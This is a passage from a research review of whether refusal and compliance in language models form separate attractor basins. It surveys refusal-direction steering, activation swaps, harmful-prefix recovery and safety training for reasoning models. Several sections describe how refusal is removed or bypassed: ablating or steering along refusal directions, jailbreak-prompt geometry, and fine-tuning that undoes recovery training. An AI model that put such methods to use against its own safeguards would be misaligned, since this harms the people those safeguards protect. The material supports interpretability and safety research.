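The eigenvalues of J_l show which patterns of disturbance grow and which shrink when the same matrix acts repeatedly. Every depth had some growing patterns, but in layers 5 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B only 17% to 30% of patterns grew and most shrank. This may help explain why the model recovered better from displacement at layers 7 and 15 than at layer 0. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in pairs that also rotate the disturbance. Rotation alone could account for some of the decay that Hahami and colleagues measured along the added vector, because a push that turns by 60° keeps its total length while its component along the original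 direction falls by half.

A disturbance can grow at first even when all of a layer's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude. Suppose a layer turns a disturbance (x, y) into (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet the disturbance (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), about ten times as long. If the same layer acts repeatedly, the disturbance eventually shrinks toward zero, but a model with a few dozen layers may stop before that happens. Fernando and Guitchounts found that trained layers have this property, especially early ones.

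They then multiplied the matrices of all the layers together to see what remained of a disturbance at the end. To count the directions that matter in the result, they used the effective rank:

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i² / Σ σ_j²

where each σ is the factor by which the layers stretch one direction. In Llama 3.1 8B the effective rank was 6.7, out of 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo 3 7B it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so this funnel, like the plateaus, is a product of training.

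On average, a random disturbance has only about 4% of its length within any given set of seven directions. The funnel could explain why random pushes have so little effect, and it implies that a well-chosen push can have a large one. But Fernando and Guitchounts go too far when they say that only about seven directions "survive". If the layers lengthened disturbances a thousandfold along seven directions and left the other 4,089 directions unchanged, the effective rank would be 7.1 without any damping. Their calculation also gives each layer a single token with no earlier text, which removes the main way attention could correct or spread a disturbance.

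A funnel of this kind determines which differences between two runs become large, but it is not an attractor either, because it does not draw the runs towards any particular state. To find an attractor, an experimenter would have to push many activations in many directions, including directions in which the disturbance grows, and measure the absolute gap between runs at every token position. The activations would have to start on both sides of a suspected boundary, as in Finlayson and colleagues' work on refusal and compliance.

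## Are there separate regions for refusal and compliance inside the model?

Experimenters need to know roughly where the two sides of a boundary between refusal and compliance lie before they can disturb activations on both sides. Most researchers start from the refusal direction, the direction in which pushing activations makes refusal more likely.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, where a few standard tokens follow the user's message. For each layer l and each of these positions i, they calculated

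r(l, i) = mean of h(l, i) over harmful instructions − mean of h(l, i) over harmless instructions

A model with 32 layers and five such positions has 160 of these vectors. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that did best on a separate set of instructions. Adding this vector had to induce refusal, removing it had to prevent refusal, and the model's other behaviour had to change little.

Adding the chosen vector at its own layer and at every token position made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

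However, successful steering along a direction does not establish that refusal and compliance occupy separate regions. Steering would also work if the model refused whenever its activation passed a threshold along that direction, so its success shows where a boundary might be, but not whether there is a basin on either side.

### More than one direction

Later researchers found that many directions can induce refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N such that every mixture

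λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. They call such a set of mixtures a cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

A single flat boundary can produce a cone like this. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation lies beyond a flat surface. The shortest push to the surface is at right angles to it, but any push less than 90° from the shortest one will also cross if it is long enough. Five directions perpendicular to each other can each be 63° from the shortest push. A push along any of them must then be 2.24 times as long to reach the surface, and no mixture of them needs a longer one. The five directions therefore form a five-dimensional cone in which every direction induces refusal.

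In practice, pushing the model's activations far along a direction can make its text incoherent. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) ranked five directions in Qwen 3 8B by importance. The first induced refusal reliably. The second did so for some sentences but soon made the model write nonsense, and the fifth never induced refusal. This could be because the later directions were poorly aligned with the shortest push to refusal, although the paper also mentions a mistake in its implementation as a possible explanation.

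Wollschläger and colleagues have better evidence for several mechanisms. They call two directions representationally independent if removing one does not change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. Perpendicular directions often fail this test because later layers mix them. They still found several directions that passed, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these together had a larger effect on refusal. Since they optimised all the directions for the same target responses, they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

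*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 categories of request, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of 66° to 53°), yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, ten of the 11 directions made the model refuse at least 85% of both harmful and harmless requests, on a test set where it had refused half of each without steering. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, a direction derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced legal or moral objections.

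Almost any two directions will look equivalent when steering makes the model refuse nearly every request, but Joad and colleagues also found a similar trade-off at weaker strengths. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found a possible reason in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They computed refusal vectors by three methods in each of two small models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections between model components that they acted through overlapped by about 90%. If refusal is a basin, it could therefore be one large region that an activation can enter from many sides.

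### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues used subtraction to compare harmful requests with harmless ones, but the models refused most of the harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones. The resulting vector could therefore represent the harmfulness of a request, the decision to refuse it, or a mixture of the two.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining activations at two token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, while at the last token of the whole prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. At this second position, harmful requests that the model was about to answer fell among the harmless ones.

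The researchers then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". This supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal, but the "No" under refusal steering is ambiguous. A reader pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply elicit words associated with refusal. "No" is such a word, so the steered model could have said it without judging whether the request was harmful.

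The separation between the directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. They found a similar pattern during the response, and in five model families. A push at a middle layer may therefore make the model treat a harmless request as harmful. The model would then refuse it as it ordinarily refuses harmful requests, whether or not there is a separate basin for refusal.

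Clusters are also weak evidence of basins because responses that begin with different words would have different activations under any mechanism. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over the first eight tokens of its responses to adversarially worded harmful requests. A score based on distances ranked a compliant response above a refusal 96% of the time, but the two groups began with different words. There were only 47 compliant responses, and they were scattered. On average, those in the test set were about as close to the refusals as to other compliant responses.

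*There Are Walls in Language Models*, a forum post about Gemma 3 27B, reports that activations form separate clusters for different types of response, with gaps between them. It describes the clusters as "geometric launchpads, not dynamical attractors". The 64 prompts came from a deliberately structured set, so some of the gaps may reflect the choice of prompts. To find basins of attraction, an experimenter has to examine what the layers do to activations in the gaps.

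### Probing activations with circles

Finlayson and colleagues did this by moving activations around circles. They took an activation x and a direction u perpendicular to it, and calculated

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1 and u also has length 1. At θ = 0 this is the original activation, and at 90° it points entirely along u. Its length never changes. Straight lines had worked poorly in preliminary tests, because activations at the far ends were so long that the layers hardly altered them.

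The researchers ran every point on the circle through one or more layers f and measured the speed at which the output moves as θ changes:

speed(θ) = ‖d f(γ(θ)) / dθ‖

Nearby points on the circle end up close together where the speed is low and spread apart where it is high. If the layers left activations unchanged, the speed would be ‖x‖ everywhere on the circle. Finlayson and colleagues interpret a stretch of low speed between two peaks as a basin.

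To find out whether real text has a special place in this landscape, they compared real activations with two kinds of realistic fakes. They made "shuffled" activations by mixing coordinates from different real ones, and "Gaussian" activations by sampling from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations. Around a single activation, real and fake speed profiles looked alike. But on a circle through two activations, real pairs had a peak of high speed between them and fake pairs generally did not. The height of this barrier distinguished real from fake pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996 in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. (An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

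The layers also lengthened real activations moderately, but often shortened fake ones. At the best layer for each model, the change in length alone distinguished real activations from Gaussian ones with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, although it was close to chance in some final layers. As fake activations passed through more layers, their lengths changed more like those of real ones, which suggests that the model moves unusual activations towards the region that real text occupies. However, the change in length is only one number per activation, and it can be the same for activations that are far apart.

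These results are good evidence of structure in activation space, but they suggest very many basins. The real pairs came from random positions in random documents, so barriers seem to separate most unrelated pieces of text. A barrier between a refusal and a compliant response would then be expected. To support the idea of two basins, an experimenter would need to show higher barriers between refusals and compliant responses than between differently worded refusals.

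### Two basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct

Finlayson and colleagues studied refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the difference between average activations at the token that ends the user's message as the refusal direction. At each token of a response, they mapped how much the layers spread out nearby activations, with the refusal direction on the vertical axis and a random direction on the horizontal axis.

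The first prompt asked why the sky is blue, and the model answered. Each activation lay in a region of low expansion, and many maps had a second, shallower region of low expansion in the refusal direction. When the model refused a plainly harmful request, many maps had a deep region around the activation and a shallow one in the compliance direction.

The researchers then repeated the harmless question and steered only the first token of the response, just far enough to reach the point of lowest speed in the refusal region. The model refused to explain why the sky is blue. Most of the later maps had several basins, and the activations tended to lie in the upper ones, on the refusal side, even though the steering had stopped.

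This is the most direct evidence so far for separate refusal and compliance basins. But it comes from one harmless and one harmful request in one model, and Finlayson and colleagues call it an "illustrative case study". They do not count how many maps had a second basin. They also do not check how often a second basin appears along directions unrelated to refusal, so the pairs of basins may not be specific to refusal.

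The later tokens aren't evidence that anything pulled the response towards refusal either, because ordinary text prediction tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, and the activations of a refusal should look like those of other refusals. The steered activation also stays in the cache. Cheng and colleagues found that when they steered every token, the vector acted mostly through the information that attention carries between positions. Keeping the attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their unsteered values reduced the effect by only 8.83%. One steered token could therefore keep influencing the response long after the steering had ended.

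### The language test

The quantitative evidence comes from an experiment that steered English text towards Chinese. Maps of English, Chinese and Greek activations showed three regions of low expansion, one per language, and the English region was the widest. If steering works by moving activations between basins, a push that stops short of the Chinese basin or overshoots it should work less well. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose the steering strength separately for each token, to land the activation at the deepest speed minimum in the Chinese direction. They compared this method with using the best single strength for all tokens, and with an ideal method that tries every strength on each token and keeps the best result.

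| Strength of the push | Chinese, Wikipedia | Clearly not Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Clearly not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen from the speed profile | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Each test used 10,000 tokens, and the improvements over a single strength were statistically significant. They were larger on general web text, which the researchers had not used to tune the single strength. The speed profile achieved about two fifths of the possible gain in Chinese tokens on web text, compared with about a tenth on Wikipedia.

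The profile therefore contains useful information about where to push, but some of the improvement could have other causes. The method leaves a token alone if its profile suggests that the text is already Chinese, while fixed steering pushes it anyway. Choosing a strength for each token also adjusts for differences in activation length. Comparing the method with pushes proportional to each activation's length would show how much the basins themselves contribute. The experiment measured only the next token, so it did not test whether a response stays in Chinese after steering stops.

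### When low expansion is not attraction

Finlayson and colleagues define compression relative to the surrounding regions, so activations in one of their basins can still move apart, as long as they separate more slowly than activations near the barrier. For an attractor, the gaps between activations have to shrink. The table compares the double well, run for one unit of time, with a single step of a different rule, y = 1.5x + tanh(3x). Each number is the factor by which a small gap between neighbouring states grows or shrinks.

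| Starting state | Double well | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 1.53 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 | 2.04 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.53 |

Both columns peak in the middle and are low on either side, so a map of relative expansion would show two basins in each. But only the double well has attractors. Under the other rule every gap grows, and if the rule acts repeatedly, states on either side of zero keep moving away from it.

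A factor below 1 would still not be enough to show a basin of attraction for refusal, since it shows only that neighbouring states move closer together, and they could all be moving towards something other than refusal. The language and pair experiments also covered only a few layers. An experimenter could resolve much of this uncertainty by starting activations at many points within the suspected refusal basin and following them to the last layer. If it is a basin of attraction, they should end up closer together, in absolute distance, and near the activations of ordinary refusals.

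### One push or many

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), a study of a different model, seems to conflict with the single-token result. Kompella and Mahajan investigated why a model that refuses a harmful request in English often answers it in a language with less training data. They used Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18.

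The model represented harmfulness in much the same way in all six languages tested. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The harmfulness direction was nearly perpendicular to the difference between refused and answered requests at every layer, which suggests that the model can detect harm without refusing.

Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single forward pass. They then decoded the activation at each later layer as if it were the last, to see how likely a refusal word had become. This raised the word's log-probability by 1.70 at layer 10, 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.31 at layer 18, the output. They describe the effect as fading within about two layers, but nearly all of the increase remained after two layers, about a third after four, and none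 at the output.

Adding the same direction at every step of the response made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% interval: 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones.

| | Finlayson and colleagues | Kompella and Mahajan, single pass | Kompella and Mahajan, every step |
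|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Sarvam-30B | Sarvam-30B |
| Strength | Enough to reach the second basin | Not stated | About 27% of the activation's length |
| Outcome measured | The whole response | Probability of a refusal word | The whole response |

The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the difference. In a separate comparison, steering Sarvam at every step produced refusal rates of 80% to 93% at layers 5, 8 and 10, but only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The failed single push was at layer 10, where repeated pushes succeed.

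Steering strength is a better explanation. Adding a vector 27% as long as an activation, at right angles to it, turns the activation by only 15°. If the refusal basin began at 40°, reaching it would take a vector 84% as long. Finlayson and colleagues do not give the angle for refusal, but they say steering a single token required a relatively high strength. They also made the model refuse a harmless question, whereas Sarvam still answered 96% of harmless requests when Kompella and Mahajan steered every step.

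The outcome measures differ even more. At Sarvam's output, the refusal word had a log-probability of about −38 without steering, or odds of roughly 1 in 50 million billion. It would not have been the next word with or without a push, and a model that reasons first is unlikely to refuse immediately. The single push could have altered the reasoning and led to a refusal hundreds of tokens later. Kompella and Mahajan do not report complete responses after a single push, so their result does not show that one push is not enough to change the decision.

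The type of model may matter for the same reason. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering reasoning models towards compliance worked 94% of the time when the models could rewrite their reasoning, but 39% when the experimenters kept the original reasoning. Kompella and Mahajan warn that their findings about generation may not apply to models that answer directly.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, provide further evidence that brief steering can work. They steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. In OLMo 3 7B, steering a single token was enough to make the model open its response to a harmful request with "Sorry" and go on to refuse. Across five tasks, brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' other abilities.

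They also derived how strong a single push must be to replace many weaker ones. For one attention head, if a push of strength λ at every position in a set S is to be replaced by one at position j, the matching strength is approximately

β = λ × (total attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

If 128 positions each receive a push of 0.1 and equal attention, a push at only one position must be 12.8 to have the same effect. If position j receives ten times as much attention as each of the others, 1.37 is enough. The formula explains why a single push at the strength normally used for every token might fail. It assumes that the rest of the context stays fixed, so it does not predict what happens over a whole response.

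Models can tolerate much stronger steering at one token than at all tokens, and the difference seems to come from steering the whole prompt. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest steering factor used for Llama was 3 when steering all tokens, but 80 when steering only the last prompt token or only the response tokens.

Even if a single push to Sarvam did fade and repeated pushes did change the outcome, a system with one basin could produce both results. Suppose a state has a single attractor at zero and returns to it according to x' = −x, and the model refuses if x is above 0.5 at the end. One push to 0.8 shrinks to 0.04 after three units of time, so the model complies. A constant push of 0.8 holds the state near 0.8, so the model refuses. Stopping the constant push distinguishes this system from a double well, because the state falls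 back below 0.5 in about half a unit of time, while a state in the second basin of a double well stays there.

Zhu and Zhu's experiments resemble this test, since steering stops after one or five tokens and the new behaviour continues. But Zhu and Zhu say they cannot tell whether a lasting internal state or the generated text carries the effect forward. For refusal, the word "Sorry" may be enough to carry it. The generated text is a less obvious explanation for their formatting tasks, where early steering affected how a model wrote its final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

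An experimenter could separate the effect of the steered activation from that of the apology by steering the first token and then removing one or the other. Recomputing the cache from the text alone would remove the steered activation but keep the apology. Replacing the apology with the opening of the original answer, while leaving the steered prompt token in the cache, would remove the apology but keep the activation. If the model went on to refuse only in the first case, the text would be causing it to keep refusing.

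## Can a response turn back once it has started?

A disturbed activation has only a few dozen layers in which to recover, but a response can run for hundreds of tokens, and the model processes everything written so far before adding each one. It therefore has far more opportunity to correct a bad start. Almost no studies have disrupted a refusal and checked whether the model returns to refusing. Most of the evidence concerns responses that have begun to comply and might still become refusals, or pairs of outcomes other than refusal and compliance.

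### Restarts under off-topic steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 how-to questions while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They steered by adding a direction from a sparse autoencoder at every token until the response ended. A judge model split each response wherever it found an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. In one response, Llama 3.3 70B explained how to calculate a probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then said it had made a mistake and gave a second explanation, which scored 75 but included a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

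With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. The last attempt was better than the first in about half of these, so the model recovered in 3.8% of all responses. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses included a restart.

McKenzie and colleagues chose topics unrelated to the question and leave steering towards harmful content to future work, so none of this concerned refusal. The difference matters because a harmful answer to a harmful request is on topic, unlike a passage about body positions, which is plainly out of place in an answer about probability.

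Recovery also depended on the strength of the steering. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the text incoherent. In the main experiment, the researchers tuned the strength for each vector so that first attempts scored 30 on average. When they instead applied ten common strengths to all the vectors, the recovery rate peaked at 1.0%, at a strength slightly below the typical tuned value. That is roughly two of the 226 or so responses at each strength. It is plausible that recovery occurs only in a narrow range of strengths, but these data are too sparse to show much about how recovery varies within it.

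If answering the question were a strong attractor, 3.8% would be a very low rate of return. However, the count excludes responses that drifted back to the topic without comment, and the steering continued throughout, so the model was running under a changed update rule.

In one of two control experiments, the researchers had the unsteered model continue the openings of steered responses that had recovered. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts. In a matched comparison, the steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of its attempts. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect anything unusual in its activations.

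The second control asked why a response stays on topic after a restart even though the steering continues. The researchers scored three kinds of steered text for relevance, using 447 recoveries:

| Text scored | Average relevance |
|---|---|
| Steered response with no prefix | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic prefix | 30.4 |
| What the model wrote after its own restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic prefix, which was as long as the text that followed the restart, accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that resist the steering. Selection may also explain some of it. They define a recovery as a restart that improved the answer, so the 54.5 is an average over successes only, whereas the continuations that averaged 30.4 were not selected for success.

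The researchers also searched for features involved in restarting by comparing the model's activations on questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions. They found 26 sparse autoencoder features. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling random features with similar activity had no such effect. The features contribute to restarts, but about three quarters of restarts still happened without them.

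Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples that begin off topic, admit the error and then answer properly. The more such examples the training included, the more often the steered model restarted, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise. They tried only one training recipe, and it didn't include steering, so other training might do better. For refusal, this means an apology in the middle of a response shouldn't be counted as a recovery without checking what comes after it.

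### True and false answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* makes the most explicit claim about unequal basins. The experiments ran Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times on each of 61 prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. Many of the prompts contained a false premise or an invented name. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated.

The next experiment swapped activations between runs of the same prompt. Putting an activation from a hallucinated run into a correct one corrupted the answer in up to 87.5% of trials, while the opposite swap corrected a hallucinated answer in at most 33.3%. The paper concludes that the hallucination basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

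Each of these rates comes from 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts, and is the best result among 28 layers. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% for corruption and 16.0% for correction. If every layer's true rates equaled these averages, there would still be a 58% chance that at least one layer reached 87.5% for corruption and a 55% chance that at least one reached 33.3% for correction. The peaks are therefore no evidence that any layer is special. When a separate sweep repeated the corruption test at the best layer and step, the rate fell from 87.5% to 58.3%.

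The gap between the two averages is too large to be chance, but a simpler explanation than unequal basins is that there are more possible wrong answers than right ones, and the model usually gets these prompts wrong anyway.

| | Ends correct | Ends hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated run after a swap, average over layers | 16.0% | – |
| Correct run after a swap, average over layers | – | 68.5% |
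| New completions of the 27 prompts | 32% | 55% |
| New completions in the paper's control | 10.4% | Not reported |

If a swap only made the model choose its answer again, hallucinated runs would become correct 10% to 32% of the time, depending on the prompts, and correct runs would become hallucinated at least 55% of the time. The observed averages fit this explanation, which doesn't require attractor basins.

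The paper compares both rates with the 10.4% control. That is a fair comparison for correction, but corruption should be compared with the rate at which answers come out wrong without a swap. The swaps at step 0 roughly measure that rate, because the model has processed only the prompt at that point, so all runs of a prompt have identical activations and the swap changes nothing. Yet corruption was between 58% and 67% at every step tested, including step 0. Swaps at later steps might still have a real effect. Testing this would require continuing the same correct runs from the same tokens without a swap.

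The claim that correction needs sustained intervention is also weakly supported. Correction occurred in 3 of 24 trials (12.5%) when the experimenter swapped activations at one step and in 8 of 24 (33.3%) when the experimenter swapped them at four. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six.

A study of refusal would need the same controls. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, a swap that only made it choose again would turn 90% of compliant responses into refusals and 10% of refusals into compliance. An experimenter could easily mistake this result for a deep refusal basin and a shallow compliance basin.

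### Refusing after harmful text has begun

Ordinary safety training is shallow, so a response that begins harmfully usually continues that way. Qi's team countered this by training models on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested how far into a response such training still works and compared it with a method that does not change the model's weights.

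The method relies on the few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn in a chat. A program pauses a response at intervals, makes a copy, adds the start-of-turn marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program ends the response there. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the response continues. In a second version, the program decides whether to stop by applying a simple linear classifier, or probe, to the activation at the marker, so the model doesn't need to write any extra tokens.

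The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B refused, or the probe stopped it, after 500 tokens of harmful text in a response. The columns are four public sets of harmful requests.

| | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery-trained model | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Original model, marker added | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
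| Original model, probe at the marker | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

For the first two rows, the researchers searched the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases. They therefore missed later refusals, and would have counted an apology as a refusal even if more harmful text followed it.

The original model's compliance looks extremely stable on this test, but the recovery-trained model's result is harder to interpret because it has two possible explanations. The model might have the same chance of turning back at every token, in which case compliance would be metastable. A constant chance of 1.6% per token would produce a refusal within 50 tokens about 56% of the time, close to the average in the table, and within 200 tokens about 96% of the time. Alternatively, just over half of the responses might turn back quickly and the others never. Counting refusals in successive blocks of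 50 tokens would distinguish the two cases.

Recovery training is also easy to undo. Just 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after 100 tokens of harmful text from 90% to 10%. After 1,000 steps, the probe still stopped more than 99% of such responses.

### A basin, or a decision that nothing reopens?

The probe's success means information about harm remains available inside the model while the harmful text continues. Zhang and colleagues trained probes on models from several families, and at the start-of-turn marker the probes distinguished harmful from harmless responses with more than 99.5% accuracy. Probes at the last token of the response did worse in every family. In Llama 3.1 8B, as responses got longer, the two groups became easier to separate at the marker and harder to separate at the last token.

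They describe this as an innate sense of harmfulness that the marker unlocks. A more modest reading is that a model has to represent what a text is about in order to predict it, and a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of examples can learn which subjects are harmful. Information that a classifier can read from a model doesn't necessarily affect the model's next token. Sarvam-30B, for instance, represented harm in requests that it then answered.

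The row with the marker but no probe is more direct evidence about basins, because there the model itself refuses. After 500 tokens of harmful text, the refusal probability q is near zero, at least over the next 50 tokens, but it rises to between 0.79 and 0.94 when the marker is added. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, showed a similar contrast. It refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but more than 95% of the time after 500 tokens if the marker came next.

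A few tokens containing no argument were enough to turn the response back, which suggests that harmful compliance is not a deep basin in every direction. It could still be a basin whose boundary is close in this one direction, but a simpler explanation is that safety training teaches models to refuse at the start of a turn, and the marker creates a new start. In the middle of a turn, the model only has to continue the text, and nothing prompts a new choice between refusing and complying. Differences between models support this explanation. The marker worked best in models with strong safety training and less well in weakly aligned ones, such as a distilled DeepSeek model, even though the probe could still detect harm in their activations.

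On this account, adding the marker begins a new response with the harmful text as context, rather than pulling the old response back to refusal. To test for a compliance basin, an experimenter could instead interrupt the harmful text with a sentence or two of refusal, without starting a new turn, and let the model continue. A return to harmful text would suggest that something pulls responses towards compliance. If the model continued the refusal, no such pull would be needed to explain the result. Neutral interruptions of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from breaking the flow of the text. Zhang and colleagues compared the marker with other inserted tokens, such as a line break, but only to see how well a probe could detect harm at each one.

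### Recovery during reasoning

Models that reason before they answer have more opportunity to turn back, because they can consider a harmful answer and then decline to give it. Open models rarely do this without special training. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. The reasoning was usually harmless throughout, but when it became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

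This correlation does not show that the reasoning caused the answer, since a prompt that gets past a model's safety training could affect both. *Chain of Risk* (2026) also describes two exceptions. In one response, the model explored harmful details in its reasoning before refusing. In another, the reasoning looked fairly benign but the answer was harmful.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trained models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a monitoring model flags the point where the reasoning first becomes unsafe. The training program saves the text up to that point and later restarts the model from it, rewarding the model if its final answer is safe. The saved examples change as the model changes.

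In the test, the trained models continued from partway through unsafe reasoning. The table gives the share of responses that ended safely, by the number of tokens of unsafe reasoning they started with.

| Model and training | 50 tokens | 250 tokens | 500 tokens | All of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 7.5% | 5.7% | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary safety reinforcement learning | 56.6% | 48.1% | 43.4% | 40.6% |
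| Qwen3-8B, training from a fixed set of unsafe starts | 60.4% | 45.3% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-ReSET | 87.7% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Self-ReSET | 74.8% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

Ordinary safety training gave Qwen3-8B much of the ability to recover from unsafe reasoning, although it never started the model from such reasoning. Training from a fixed set of unsafe openings added almost nothing. The theory of critical windows does not settle whether training from unsafe openings carries over to new ones. In this case, the fixed set generalised poorly, and using openings that the model kept producing during training worked much better.

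Long unsafe reasoning doesn't by itself prevent a model from recovering. If unsafe reasoning carried a model deeper into a basin, recovery should become harder as the reasoning gets longer. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fits this pattern, because its recovery rate fell by almost half. But the rate fell by less than seven percentage points for Qwen3-8B, which had the same training.

Recovery seems to depend more on how easily the model can recognise the problem. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test in which harmful intent gradually enters otherwise benign reasoning. The DeepSeek model from the table recovered only 23.5% of the time in this test, and a related 8-billion-parameter model recovered 37%. The original versions of both models never recovered. A correction that depends on recognising harm in the text would often fail when the harm appears gradually, and it could work without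 any general pull towards refusal.

A short interruption can also redirect reasoning. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), a second model scored the reasoning of six multimodal models for safety, and a program inserted a brief reminder to think safely whenever the score fell too low. This reduced the share of harmful responses by 30 to 60 percentage points on adversarial test sets. Intervening in the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough. The "steering" is inserted text that stays in the context for the rest of the response, so its lasting effect does not require a basin of attraction either.

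Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason harmfully about harmful requests and then answer safely. The training rewarded harmful content in the reasoning, up to a limit, and separately rewarded a safe answer. The model often wrote out how it might comply before it refused, so q can be close to 1 while every sentence so far reads as compliance. Researchers who sorted these unfinished responses by their wording would put them in the wrong basin. They would need to sample continuations to find out how the responses were likely to end.

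### Diffusion language models

The models discussed so far never change a token once they have written it. A diffusion language model starts a response as a row of blank, or masked, positions. At each step, the model predicts a token for every position and the program commits some of the predictions, until no blanks remain. The prediction for a position can change many times before it is committed, but under the standard procedure a committed token is final.

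In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of generation and found that the sampling method plays a central role in refusal, separate from the model's learned representations. Under the attractor hypothesis, the sampling method is part of the update rule, so any basins would depend on both the model and its decoding procedure, and the same weights could have different basins under different procedures.

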